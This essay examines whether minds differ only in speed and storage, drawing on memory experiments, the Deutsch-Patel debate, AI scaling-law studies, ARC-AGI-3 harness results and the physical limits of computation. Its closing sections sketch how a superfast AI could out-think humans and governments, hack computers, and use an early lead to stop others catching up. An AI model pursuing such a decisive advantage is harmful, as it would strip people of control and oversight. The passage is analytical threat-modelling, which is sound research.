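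The student was a keen runner and learned to hear groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He then combined these groups into larger ones so he could recall them in order. When tested with letters instead of digits, he could repeat only about six.

If practice had enlarged his working memory, he should have remembered more letters as well. A random digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so his span for digits had grown from about 23 bits to about 262. But he could still recall only about six random consonants, which carry about 26 bits, roughly the same as his digit span before practice. His improvement came from new content, a method he had learned that used his knowledge of running to store digits quickly in long-term memory.

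This supports the idea that long-term storage can sometimes substitute for working memory, given the right method. It doesn't show that he could reason about 79 things at once, because repeating a list is easier than working out how its items relate. The method also depended on running times he already knew, and it did not help with material unlike them.

The experiment also gives a reason for caution when comparing species. After a year of practice, or about 10,000 trials, chimpanzees remembered the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people did. With six numerals, they were right 65 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for people. It is hard to tell how much of the chimpanzees' performance came from storage and how much from methods they had learned during practice.

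Learned methods can also accumulate over generations without any change in the brain. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* estimates that sequences of marks by early hunter-gatherers in central Europe could carry about as much information as the first stage of proto-cuneiform, the forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia. Later scripts carried more. The marks can show only the minimum their makers were capable of, so the gap between them and later writing is not evidence that the makers' minds had less capacity than ours.

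### What Patel's twins show

Deutsch thinks that knowledge of this kind explains nearly all the differences in what people can understand. Patel objected that some American adults struggle with everyday reading and arithmetic. Deutsch replied that if almost a quarter of the population had such difficulties, the cause could not be hardware. He allowed exceptions for brain damage and for people who reach the limits of their memory or speed.

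Deutsch compared these adults with a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Nothing in the man's brain prevents him from learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to move to a foreign country and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Patel found it strange that people would choose both to do badly on tests and to take worse-paid jobs that demand less thought. He thought it simpler to suppose they have less cognitive power. Deutsch answered that calling those jobs less demanding assumes what Patel was trying to prove. In a culture where every good job required Mandarin, the man who never learned it would look equally limited.

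The Mandarin example shows that people can lack a skill without lacking the ability to learn it. But it works best for skills that people could learn and choose not to, and it is much less plausible that so many adults chose not to learn how to total a deposit slip. A bad school or an undiagnosed reading disorder could also have kept them from learning.

Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. If separated twins share nothing that affects IQ except their genes, the correlation between their scores equals the share of the variation that comes from genes, which would be 80 per cent. The true share is lower if adoption agencies tend to place twins in similar homes. Patel also said that skull size correlates with IQ, at about 0.3.

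Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere. For example, the number of films an actor makes in a year might match the number of bird flu outbreaks. He also suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some aspect of a child's appearance, and that how they treat the child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half might determine IQ. Identical twins look alike, so different families might treat them the same way.

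Neither answer is very convincing. A chance correlation between films and bird flu should disappear with more years of data, and researchers can likewise check whether the twin correlation is a coincidence by testing more twins. The suggestion about appearance is possible, but by Deutsch's own standard it is a poor explanation because it is easy to vary. He could replace the age of four with seven, or appearance with tone of voice, and it would explain the scores just as well. It does at least predict that unrelated children who look alike should also have similar IQs.

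Deutsch's remark that software can be genetic without being immutable gives him a better reply. Twin studies suggest that genes affect IQ, but they don't show how. Genes might affect working memory, speed, curiosity or an inborn habit of thought that a person could later change. A highly heritable trait can also respond to teaching, because heritability describes what causes people to differ under the conditions they have actually lived in. His view that most people could learn much more than they do is therefore compatible with the twin studies, but his suggestion that the differences between people come mainly from culture fits them badly.

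Research on working memory raises a further problem for Deutsch. He said that people do not use their memory to the full, and gave the example that he did not need his knowledge of the piano during the conversation. That is true of long-term memory, but anyone who tries to repeat ten random digits reaches the limit of working memory within seconds. His exception for people who use up all their memory may therefore apply to most people whenever they think about something complicated.

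Egan's claim does not require Deutsch's view of human differences. Egan expects some minds to be faster than others or to hold more at once, and his claim allows those advantages to come from either genes or schooling. If twins have similar IQs because they inherited similar working memories, that is consistent with the speed-and-storage claim. An inherited learning rule that study could not change would be a structural difference, but it would refute the reach version only if it kept a person from understanding something however long they tried. An IQ test can't show this, because everyone takes it in the same short time and without a notebook.

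## Evidence from machine learning: architecture and scale

Machine learning offers a more direct test of the speed-and-storage claim than comparisons between people or species, because engineers can reorganise an artificial neural network while keeping its size roughly the same and measure the effect. Researchers cannot do the equivalent with a human brain.

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the network's predictions on huge amounts of text. Training does not change the network's architecture, which specifies what the formula multiplies and adds, and in what order.

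The architecture and the training rule are structure, because learning cannot change them. The number of parameters is a form of storage, and their values after training are content. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, so doubling the processor's speed doubles the training computation a network gets in a month.

### When a better design is only a faster one

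Suppose a new architecture reaches a certain level of skill with a quarter of the computation the old one needed. If the saving is still fourfold at much higher levels of skill, the new architecture gives exactly the same benefit as a processor four times as fast, and the version of the claim about the computation required survives. If the saving keeps growing as the level of skill rises, that version fails.

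To apply this test, we need to know how a network's performance improves with computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this for networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. They scored each network by its average log loss per token, where lower is better. The loss followed power laws, now usually called scaling laws. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Using ten times as much computation, divided well between a larger network and more text, multiplied it by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. These gains are small, but they continued over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of stopping.

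Much of the evidence from machine learning supports the speed-and-storage claim. When Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed, the shape of the network hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Larger networks also needed fewer examples to reach the same loss under the same training rule, so more storage can partly make up for a shortage of data.

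However, those networks were all transformers, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. In a transformer, each position in a text can draw directly on every earlier position. Most language models before then were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size. The best-known kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory). When Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same text, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. So architecture made a difference, though this comparison does not show whether extra speed could have made up for it.

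### A saving that grows

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, come close to running the test. They trained three kinds of network on the same web text: an LSTM, a modern transformer, and a "retro" transformer without four refinements that became standard after 2017. The transformers ranged from 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the size of the training steps separately for each kind and recorded the lowest loss at each level of computation.

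They then subtracted 1.9 from every loss. This was their estimate of the loss that no predictor could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining loss was about 86.2 · C^−0.093 for the modern transformer and 39.7 · C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training computation. The exponents matter most because they determine how quickly the loss falls as C grows.

Setting the two expressions equal shows how much computation each network needs to reach the same loss. If the LSTM uses C operations, the transformer needs a number proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The ratio of the LSTM's computation to the transformer's therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in C. If the exponents were equal, this ratio would be the same for every C.

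In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reduce the remaining loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute budgets. At 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they estimate a gain of 352 times from replacing LSTMs with early transformers. By this test, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is more than a fixed speedup. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the gain as a single factor of about 7, but no single factor can describe the gain if it depends on scale.

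Most other changes to the architecture look like extra speed. Each of the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues removed saved less than a factor of two in computation, and the retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. They treat these savings as constant across scales. If the two exponents were exact, the saving would grow by about 10 per cent with every tenfold increase in computation, which is small compared with the near doubling for LSTMs.

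Gundlach and colleagues can account for a gain in efficiency of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023 at the largest computing budgets. Measured in logarithms, 88 per cent of that gain comes from two changes whose value depends on scale: the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text. The rule accounted for a gain of about 3.7 times by 2023. Developers found it by experiment and could apply it to the transformers they already had, so it weakens the claim less than the change of architecture does.

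The mixture-of-experts design may be a third change of this kind. A mixture-of-experts network is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a constant twofold saving, based on earlier studies. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies, one that found a sevenfold saving at 10^22 operations and one that found a twentyfold saving at 10^20. Their estimates differ, but both studies found that the saving grows with scale. Part of the benefit is storage, since such a network can hold many more parameters without performing more operations per token.

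### How far to trust the exponents

The 352-fold gap is an extrapolation to budgets roughly 100,000 times larger than any Gundlach and colleagues tested. If the true difference between the exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, their total of 3,360 would become anything from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and have studied the scaling of LSTMs much less. A better way of training LSTMs might still narrow the gap. Their procedure, for example, traced each of the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time.

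Earlier evidence was mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies that found almost the same exponents for different architectures, and one on speech in which transformers improved faster than LSTMs. The exponents also depend on what the network learns. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on text from progressively simpler language models, and the exponent changed steadily as the text became simpler. An architecture's advantage on web text may therefore be larger or smaller on other material.

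An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a summary of fixed size, while a transformer keeps a record of every token in the passage. Someone who accepts the speed-and-storage claim could say that the transformer's advantage is simply a larger working memory, which would explain why the LSTMs that Kaplan and colleagues tested did worse on later tokens.

I think this is partly right, but it doesn't remove the difference in structure. Engineers can give an LSTM a larger summary, but doubling the summary's size roughly quadruples both the number of parameters that update it and the computation per token. Gundlach and colleagues enlarged the summary in their bigger LSTMs, and the gap still grew, even though their passages were only 128 tokens long. Although how much a system can hold is a matter of storage, the computation it needs to hold and use more depends on its architecture.

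None of this affects the reach version, because the fitted curves imply that an LSTM with enough computation and text could match any loss a transformer reached.

### Better text or better networks?

Developers also improve their models by training them on better text, which changes what a network learns but not its structure. Estimates of progress often combine the gains from better data and better structure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They estimated how much computation alone adds to capability by comparing models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same family share methods and data but differ in computation. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods.

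The central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but the result depends heavily on the model family used. The first two Llama families give factors of about 5 and 4, and the third gives about 20. Including statistical uncertainty, the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The estimated sixfold annual saving is not evidence that better design amounts to extra speed, because Ho and colleagues assume that the saving is the same at every scale. They acknowledge this assumption and say they had too little data to test it.

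In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tried to separate the gains from better model designs from the gains from better training text. They trained small models using different combinations of designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. At a budget of 10^19 operations, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the computation, while switching from the oldest design to the newest helped only as much as using 3.7 times. The gains were mostly independent, so a model could benefit from better text without a new design.

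This favours the claim, since it suggests that a network's training data can matter more than its design. But the oldest design in the comparison was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch to transformers, the architectural change with the largest known effect. The experimenters also point out that many design improvements make large training runs possible, for example by preventing the parameters from suddenly jumping to useless values. Such improvements save little computation in a small model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that better data and a few scale-dependent changes may explain most of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a steady stream of new algorithms.

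### Answering at once and writing things down

The experiments compare how well networks learn, but architecture also limits what a network can compute even with the best possible parameters. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only a limited class of problems if it must answer immediately. The layers run one after another, and each processes the whole text in parallel. A longer text adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the network cannot carry out a chain of dependent steps that grows with the length of the text.

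Suppose five people sit in numbered chairs, and a list of instructions tells them to swap places, first 2 with 5, then 1 with 3, and so on. A person can work out who ends up where by following the list with a finger and keeping track of five names. If a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length, because each swap depends on the result of all the earlier ones.

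A transformer can overcome this difficulty if it can write down the seating after every swap and read it back before the next. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that such written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve problems like the one with the chairs. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, such as n² or n³ for a problem of n symbols, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as a fixed power of the length.

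This fits the speed-and-storage claim very well. A transformer's structure limits what it can compute without written steps, as the claim allows for systems below the threshold of universality. When it can write out steps, it can compute what other computers can, and the written text serves the same purpose as Egan's notebook. As with Turing's universal machine, somebody still has to find the right program. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

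It remains unclear how many steps each design above the threshold needs. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) compares three designs on problems made of nested parts, such as a logical formula with many brackets. A plain transformer can solve these problems if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. A recurrent network can solve them with a running summary of the input that grows just as slowly, if the parts arrive in a convenient order. A transformer that writes down its steps needs no extra layers, but in the proposed method the number of steps grows in proportion to the problem's size. Each design is better than the others in some respect.

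Fewer rounds do not always mean fewer operations, though. With 1,000 swaps, a system could combine the instructions in pairs, keep combining the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds instead of 1,000, but it would still perform 999 combinations. Since speed here means operations per unit of time, a system that does hundreds of them at once is faster. Some of the advantages of "latent thought", in which a network feeds its internal state back through its layers instead of writing words, are also advantages in speed. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), this method is more efficient for parallel work, while written steps chosen partly at random are better for some estimation problems. Researchers are still studying which tasks need written steps, the subject of *Ceiling of a Task* (2026).

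### One model with two kinds of memory

A result from September 2026 shows how much a system's performance can depend on what it is allowed to remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. People can solve all the games, and a system's score depends partly on how many actions it takes compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model each state of the game and passes the model's moves back to the game.

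ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for one OpenAI model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which replaces a long record with a summary. ARC Prize ran the model at six reasoning-effort settings, which affect how much it reasons before acting.

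| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. I find it more striking that the model did far better with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. More thinking before each move did not make up for losing earlier thoughts. On games the model solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

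OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

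All this could be counted as storage. A detective who lost her working notes every evening, and kept only a list of the places she had visited, would do much better if she got the notes back, though her ability to reason would be the same. The private reasoning is like those notes, because a system that can still consult it has more information about the game.

Compaction is harder to classify. OpenAI's version had a limit of 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI says the two limits are similar in practice because most of the text consists of game grids, which use about one token per character. The amount of space was therefore about the same, but its contents changed. For example, a good summary keeps the rule that red doors need a red key and leaves out forty failed attempts to open one.

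A method for choosing what to keep in memory is content if the model learned it. Astra learned something of this kind when it invented a compact shorthand for its notes in the standard harness, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to the machinery in one game. But if the provider builds in a procedure for managing memory that the model cannot alter, that procedure is part of the system's structure. Calling it storage just because it concerns memory would be the kind of relabelling that makes the speed-and-storage claim impossible to test.

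The answer also depends on whether the harness counts as part of the mind. If it does, the two scores come from two minds with different structures; if only the network counts, they come from one mind playing the same games under better and worse conditions. Either way, we can't tell how many of the 37 points came from storage and how many from structure, because the Provider Adapter changed both at once. A cleaner experiment would keep the amount of retained text equal and vary only how the system selects it.

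Part of the gain came from the model rather than the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7 per cent against 7.8 per cent, both in the standard harness. The scores do not show how much of that jump came from a larger network, better training data or a different architecture.

### Are any of these systems flexible learners?

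The claim applies only to flexible learners, and the networks in the best-controlled experiments were far from flexible. A 29-million-parameter model that predicts web text slightly better than another does not understand anything that the other is unable to understand.

Astra is a much better candidate. It learned to play unfamiliar games, and with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. In another harness that let it run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the patrols. Defenders of the claim expect a flexible learner to acquire methods in this way, with no change to its network.

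But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Deutsch denies that current AI systems are universal explainers. The test he discussed with Altman depends on how a system came to choose its problem, and somebody else chose these games for Astra. On his view, none of today's architectures is an explainer, so even very large differences between them would not count against the claim.

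That reply defends the claim, but it also means that the successes of scaling are not evidence for it. If a transformer is not a flexible learner, its steady improvement with more parameters and computation doesn't show what more speed and storage would do for a mind that is one.

A more decisive test would give two architectures that can both learn new games the same training data and compare how much computation each needs as the games get harder. A constant ratio would support the cost version in exactly the cases it covers, and a growing ratio would count against it. The experiment would be expensive, since the standard-harness run that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000 to play the games, excluding the cost of training the model.

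## What greater speed and storage alone would allow

Even if the speed-and-storage claim is true in its practical version, and no redesign would make an important difference to a mind that can already learn flexibly, minds could still differ enormously. The claim doesn't limit how fast a mind can run or how much it can store. Physics does, but human brains fall far short of the physical limits.

### A million years of thought in one year

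Neurons fire about 100 times a second at most. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, cites a resulting rule from neuroscience that anything a person can do in one second, such as recognising a friend, takes the brain at most about a hundred steps in a row. The brain performs far more than a hundred operations in that second because billions of neurons work at once, but it can't complete a long chain in which each step depends on the one before.

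A processor from 2013 could perform about 10^14 operations in a row in one day, or a little over a billion a second. Yudkowsky compares this with an imaginary conversation that has gone on without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds. That conversation would contain about 10^12 remarks. The processor could perform that many operations in about 15 minutes.

The processor's steps are therefore about ten million times as fast as a neuron's, but a mind running on it would not be ten million times as fast as ours. Each processor step does much less than a neuron does, and a single processor would have to update the neurons one after another. Running a human mind a million times faster would take hardware that updates every neuron at once, with about ten processor cycles for each update. Nobody has built such a machine, though faster components would make the task easier.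 Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, cites transistors that switched in 7.8 picoseconds, fast enough to switch more than a thousand times in those ten cycles.

The table converts calendar time into subjective time, meaning the time that seems to pass for the faster mind.

| Calendar time | Subjective time at 10,000 times human speed | Subjective time at 1,000,000 times human speed |
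|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| 32 seconds | 3.7 days | 1 year |
| 1 hour | 1.1 years | 114 years |
| 8 hours | 9 years | 913 years |
| 1 year | 10,000 years | 1 million years |

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) illustrates the effect of greater speed with a friend who drops a teacup. The cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. At 10,000 times human speed, you could watch it fall for an hour and a quarter, and at a million times, for five days.

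These figures assume that each step takes less time. Extra neurons working in parallel would not shorten a chain of dependent steps. Yudkowsky gives the example of the transistor, which nobody could have invented until somebody else had discovered electricity.

### The physical ceilings

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B · T · ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The basic laws of physics don't destroy information, so when a computer erases a bit, the information must move elsewhere. If it goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, it becomes heat. At body temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A human brain uses about 20 watts, which is enough for almost 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

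Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because its input can be worked out from its output. AND does lose information, because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation using only reversible operations, so thinking need not release any fixed amount of heat per step. In practice, though, computers make errors, and they have to erase information to correct them.

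Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the maximum computing speed of one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. He started from a theorem of quantum mechanics that a system with average energy E needs at least a time πħ/2E to change into a state that measurement can always distinguish from the first, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If every logical operation is a change of this kind, the system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. A kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, by E = mc², so the limit is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't raise the total, because each component then works more slowly.

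Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of energy confined to a litre could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, based on the number of distinguishable states it could take.

Both figures assume that the computer turns all its mass into usable energy and that somebody controls it perfectly. Its memory would be radiation at more than 500 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The computer could remove its errors fast enough only if fewer than one operation in 10^10 went wrong. Even then, removing them would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

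Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more relevant to minds that somebody might build. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram stored one bit, the kilogram would hold about 10^25 bits and perform about 10^40 operations a second. If a human mind takes 10^15 operations a second, the kilogram is fast enough to run 10^25 minds, but it has only one bit of memory for each. If each mind also needs 10^15 bits, storage limits the kilogram to ten billion minds.

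In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) casts doubt on the limit on speed by disputing the assumption that every operation takes the computer to a fully distinguishable state. He designed a quantum computer that is always in a combination of many neighbouring stages of its computation, so one more step hardly changes its state. It passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many steps the computation has. In the basic design, the computer slows down as the number of steps grows, but the energy it needs falls faster, so the ratio of speed to energy has no upper limit.

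The design needs about one extra quantum bit per step to track its progress, so longer computations need a larger computer. Jordan concludes that a real limit on speed must also assume limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats this point, though *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) derives a limit on the number of operations from energy alone. Lloyd's 5.4 × 10^50 is therefore a good estimate under his assumptions but not a proven maximum.

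Patel asked Deutsch whether a finite supply of matter would also limit how much knowledge anyone could create. Deutsch guessed that there is no such limit, since theories of cosmology change about every ten years. He added that any such limit would come from the universe, not from anything inherent in our hardware. That seems right, because it would apply to aliens and machines as well as humans.

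### Large minds and fast minds

A mind cannot have both unlimited speed and unlimited storage. Signals travel no faster than light, so they take longer to cross a larger mind, and the same delay seems longer to a faster mind.

Suppose a mind can work as a single unit only if signals cross it within 10 milliseconds of its own subjective time. Delays in the human brain range from a few milliseconds to about 100, according to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a post about planet-sized computers. If d is the longest acceptable delay, s is the speed-up and c is the speed of light, the greatest possible width is

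w = c · d / s.

At human speed, this gives 3,000 kilometres, a little less than the width of the Moon. At a thousand times human speed, it gives 3 kilometres, and at a million times, 3 metres. Volume falls with the cube of the width, so each tenfold increase in speed leaves a thousandth of the space for storage.

A computer three metres wide is still large enough for a mind like ours. One 15 centimetres wide, about the size of a brain, could run 20 million times as fast as a human before the delay exceeded 10 milliseconds. Sandberg also cites an estimate that molecular memory could hold 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre, which would put about 7 × 10^28 bits in a ball 3 metres wide. The conflict between speed and storage becomes serious only if a mind needs far more storage than this or the available technology is much less compact.

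Heat may force a choice much sooner. A ball's volume grows faster than its surface, so a large ball has more trouble losing heat. Suppose the ball cools only by radiating from its surface and produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly as modern chips do. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that the ball would melt if its radius exceeded 29 centimetres. Pumping coolant through the ball helps, but the pipes take up space.

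A computer that runs more slowly can be built much larger, because its circuits produce less heat. In one proposed kind of circuit, running at 3 per cent of full speed cuts the heat to a thousandth, which lets the radius of a ball-shaped computer grow from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The larger ball has a billion times the volume and performs about 30 million times as many operations per second in total. It would be a bad choice for a long chain of dependent steps, however, because each part runs much more slowly.

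Lloyd describes an extreme case of the same conflict. In his one-litre computer, each bit can change about ten billion times while a signal crosses the computer, so distant parts must work mostly on their own. Compressing its kilogram of matter into a black hole would let signals travel quickly between any two bits, but storage would fall from 2 × 10^31 bits to about 4 × 10^16, or roughly 5,000 terabytes. Nobody knows whether a black hole could compute anything useful.

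If a mind is both very large and very fast, its parts must communicate slowly relative to how fast they think, more like people exchanging letters than regions of one brain. Light takes 40 milliseconds to cross a planet-sized computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres. At a million times human speed, that is 11 hours of subjective time, and getting an answer from the far side would take 22.

Two such minds with the same speed and storage can spend very different amounts of time waiting for facts, depending on how their builders divide them up. Suppose a line of reasoning has 1,000 steps. If every step needs a fact from the far side of the mind, the mind spends about two and a half years of subjective time waiting. Keeping related facts together, so that only ten steps need a distant fact, cuts the wait to about nine days.

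A defender of the speed-and-storage claim can reply that a flexible learner could rearrange its own memory, so the arrangement would be part of the mind's content rather than its structure. This works for where facts are stored, but less well for the number of parts, the connections between them and the amount of memory near each processor. If learning can't change these, they are structure. The example doesn't count against the reach version, because the badly arranged mind eventually reaches the same conclusion. But it does mean that anyone who adds large amounts of speed and storage to a mind must also make decisions about its structure.

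### Thinking against a deadline

Egan made an exception for responding to events in real time. Competition, negotiation and danger happen in real time, so the exception covers much of what one mind might want or fear from another.

If a human negotiator takes ten seconds to consider an offer, an opponent who thinks a million times as fast has almost four months to prepare for every possible answer. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a sudden danger, and in that time the opponent has nearly three days to think. Yudkowsky asks at what point machines will act faster than governments, which take weeks or months to respond, and faster than individuals, who take seconds or minutes. If a government took four weeks to respond, the same opponent would have about 77,000 years to think.

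Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if machines greatly speed up technological change, even without any single mind being this fast, people will have to make decisions in much less time than their institutions were designed for. That would leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

A mind that thinks very fast still has to wait for a lorry to arrive or for voters to go to the polls. *Superintelligence 5*, summarising Bostrom, notes that such a mind would find the world very slow and might cope by living in a virtual world or using a tiny body. Its advantage would be greatest where acting takes hardly longer than thinking, as in trading shares or breaking into computers, but would also be large wherever a plan made in advance decides the outcome.

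This is all consistent with the speed-and-storage claim, since speed is one of the limits it includes. But it undermines the comfort people might take from the claim, because humans could eventually understand everything a faster mind can and still lose every contest with it.

### Rapid growth without a better kind of mind

Even if speed and storage are the only limits on further cognitive improvement, machines might still leave humans far behind, though some people infer that they never could. Suppose engineers built a machine with exactly the abilities of a good human scientist. Without giving it a new kind of understanding, they could run it faster, make a million copies, and give every copy the best known methods in each field. If one copy spent twenty years learning chemistry, they could copy what it had learned too.

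People in the eleventh century had brains very like ours, but no electricity, vaccines or computers. Yudkowsky thinks that time is by far the most obvious explanation of the difference, because people made the discoveries one after another. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience a thousand years in less than nine hours. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that being much better in only one or two respects might give a decisive advantage. Groups of humans have often gained such an advantage over others from fairly small leads in science, technology or planning.

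But nobody could repeat those thousand years in nine hours, because faster thought does not supply new data. Let f be the share of a project's time that researchers spend thinking, and s the factor by which their thinking speeds up. The project then takes

(1 − f) + f/s

of its original time. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thought and one year of waiting for experiments, a millionfold speed-up reduces the thinking to less than five minutes, but the project still takes a year. It is only ten times as fast as before.

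The answer therefore depends heavily on f, which differs between fields. Yudkowsky points out that mathematicians need almost nothing except thought, while astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescopes. He also argues that f is high in most fields, because most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers are the bottleneck, not the equipment. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute of their instruments' time.

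That argument works for small increases in speed. Once thinking takes almost no time, equipment becomes the bottleneck, even in a laboratory that now closes at night. Faster researchers would then have good reason to build faster equipment, but building it also takes time. Yudkowsky mentions laboratories that make custom proteins in 72 hours, which would be about 8,200 subjective years for a mind running a million times faster than ours.

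*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "simply absurd" that AI could go from below human level to far above it in hours or days, because scientific and engineering projects do not work on that timescale. Past projects are good evidence of how long experiments and construction take. They are weaker evidence of how long the rest of the work must take, because all of them were limited to the speed of human thought. Progress at ten or a hundred times the current rate would be much slower than Bostrom's fastest scenario, but at a hundred times the rate, a century of progress would still take only a year.

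In 2013, Yudkowsky doubted that faster hardware would be a key continuing cause of rapid growth in machine intelligence, and expected better algorithms to matter more. If the speed-and-storage claim is true, a machine could still improve by learning better algorithms, but not by changing its structure. Rapid growth would still be possible, but it would have one fewer source.

### Keeping pace by using the same hardware

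Deutsch told Patel that machines need not outpace people. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he said, "we can use that very computer or that very technology" to make our own thinking just as fast. He applied the same argument to memory. Patel doubted that people could expand their brains so easily, but they moved on before either argued the point.

Nothing in physics seems to rule out what Deutsch describes. But to keep pace, people would need access to the technology, a safe way to connect it to their brains, and some assurance that they would still be the same people afterward.

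People would need access early, not just eventually. Getting an ordinary invention a month before others rarely matters much. But a group that could think a million times faster for thirty days before anyone else would gain about 82,000 years of thought, which it might use to prevent others from catching up. Deutsch's "we" also includes everybody, but a new technology usually has an owner and a price, which could exclude some people.

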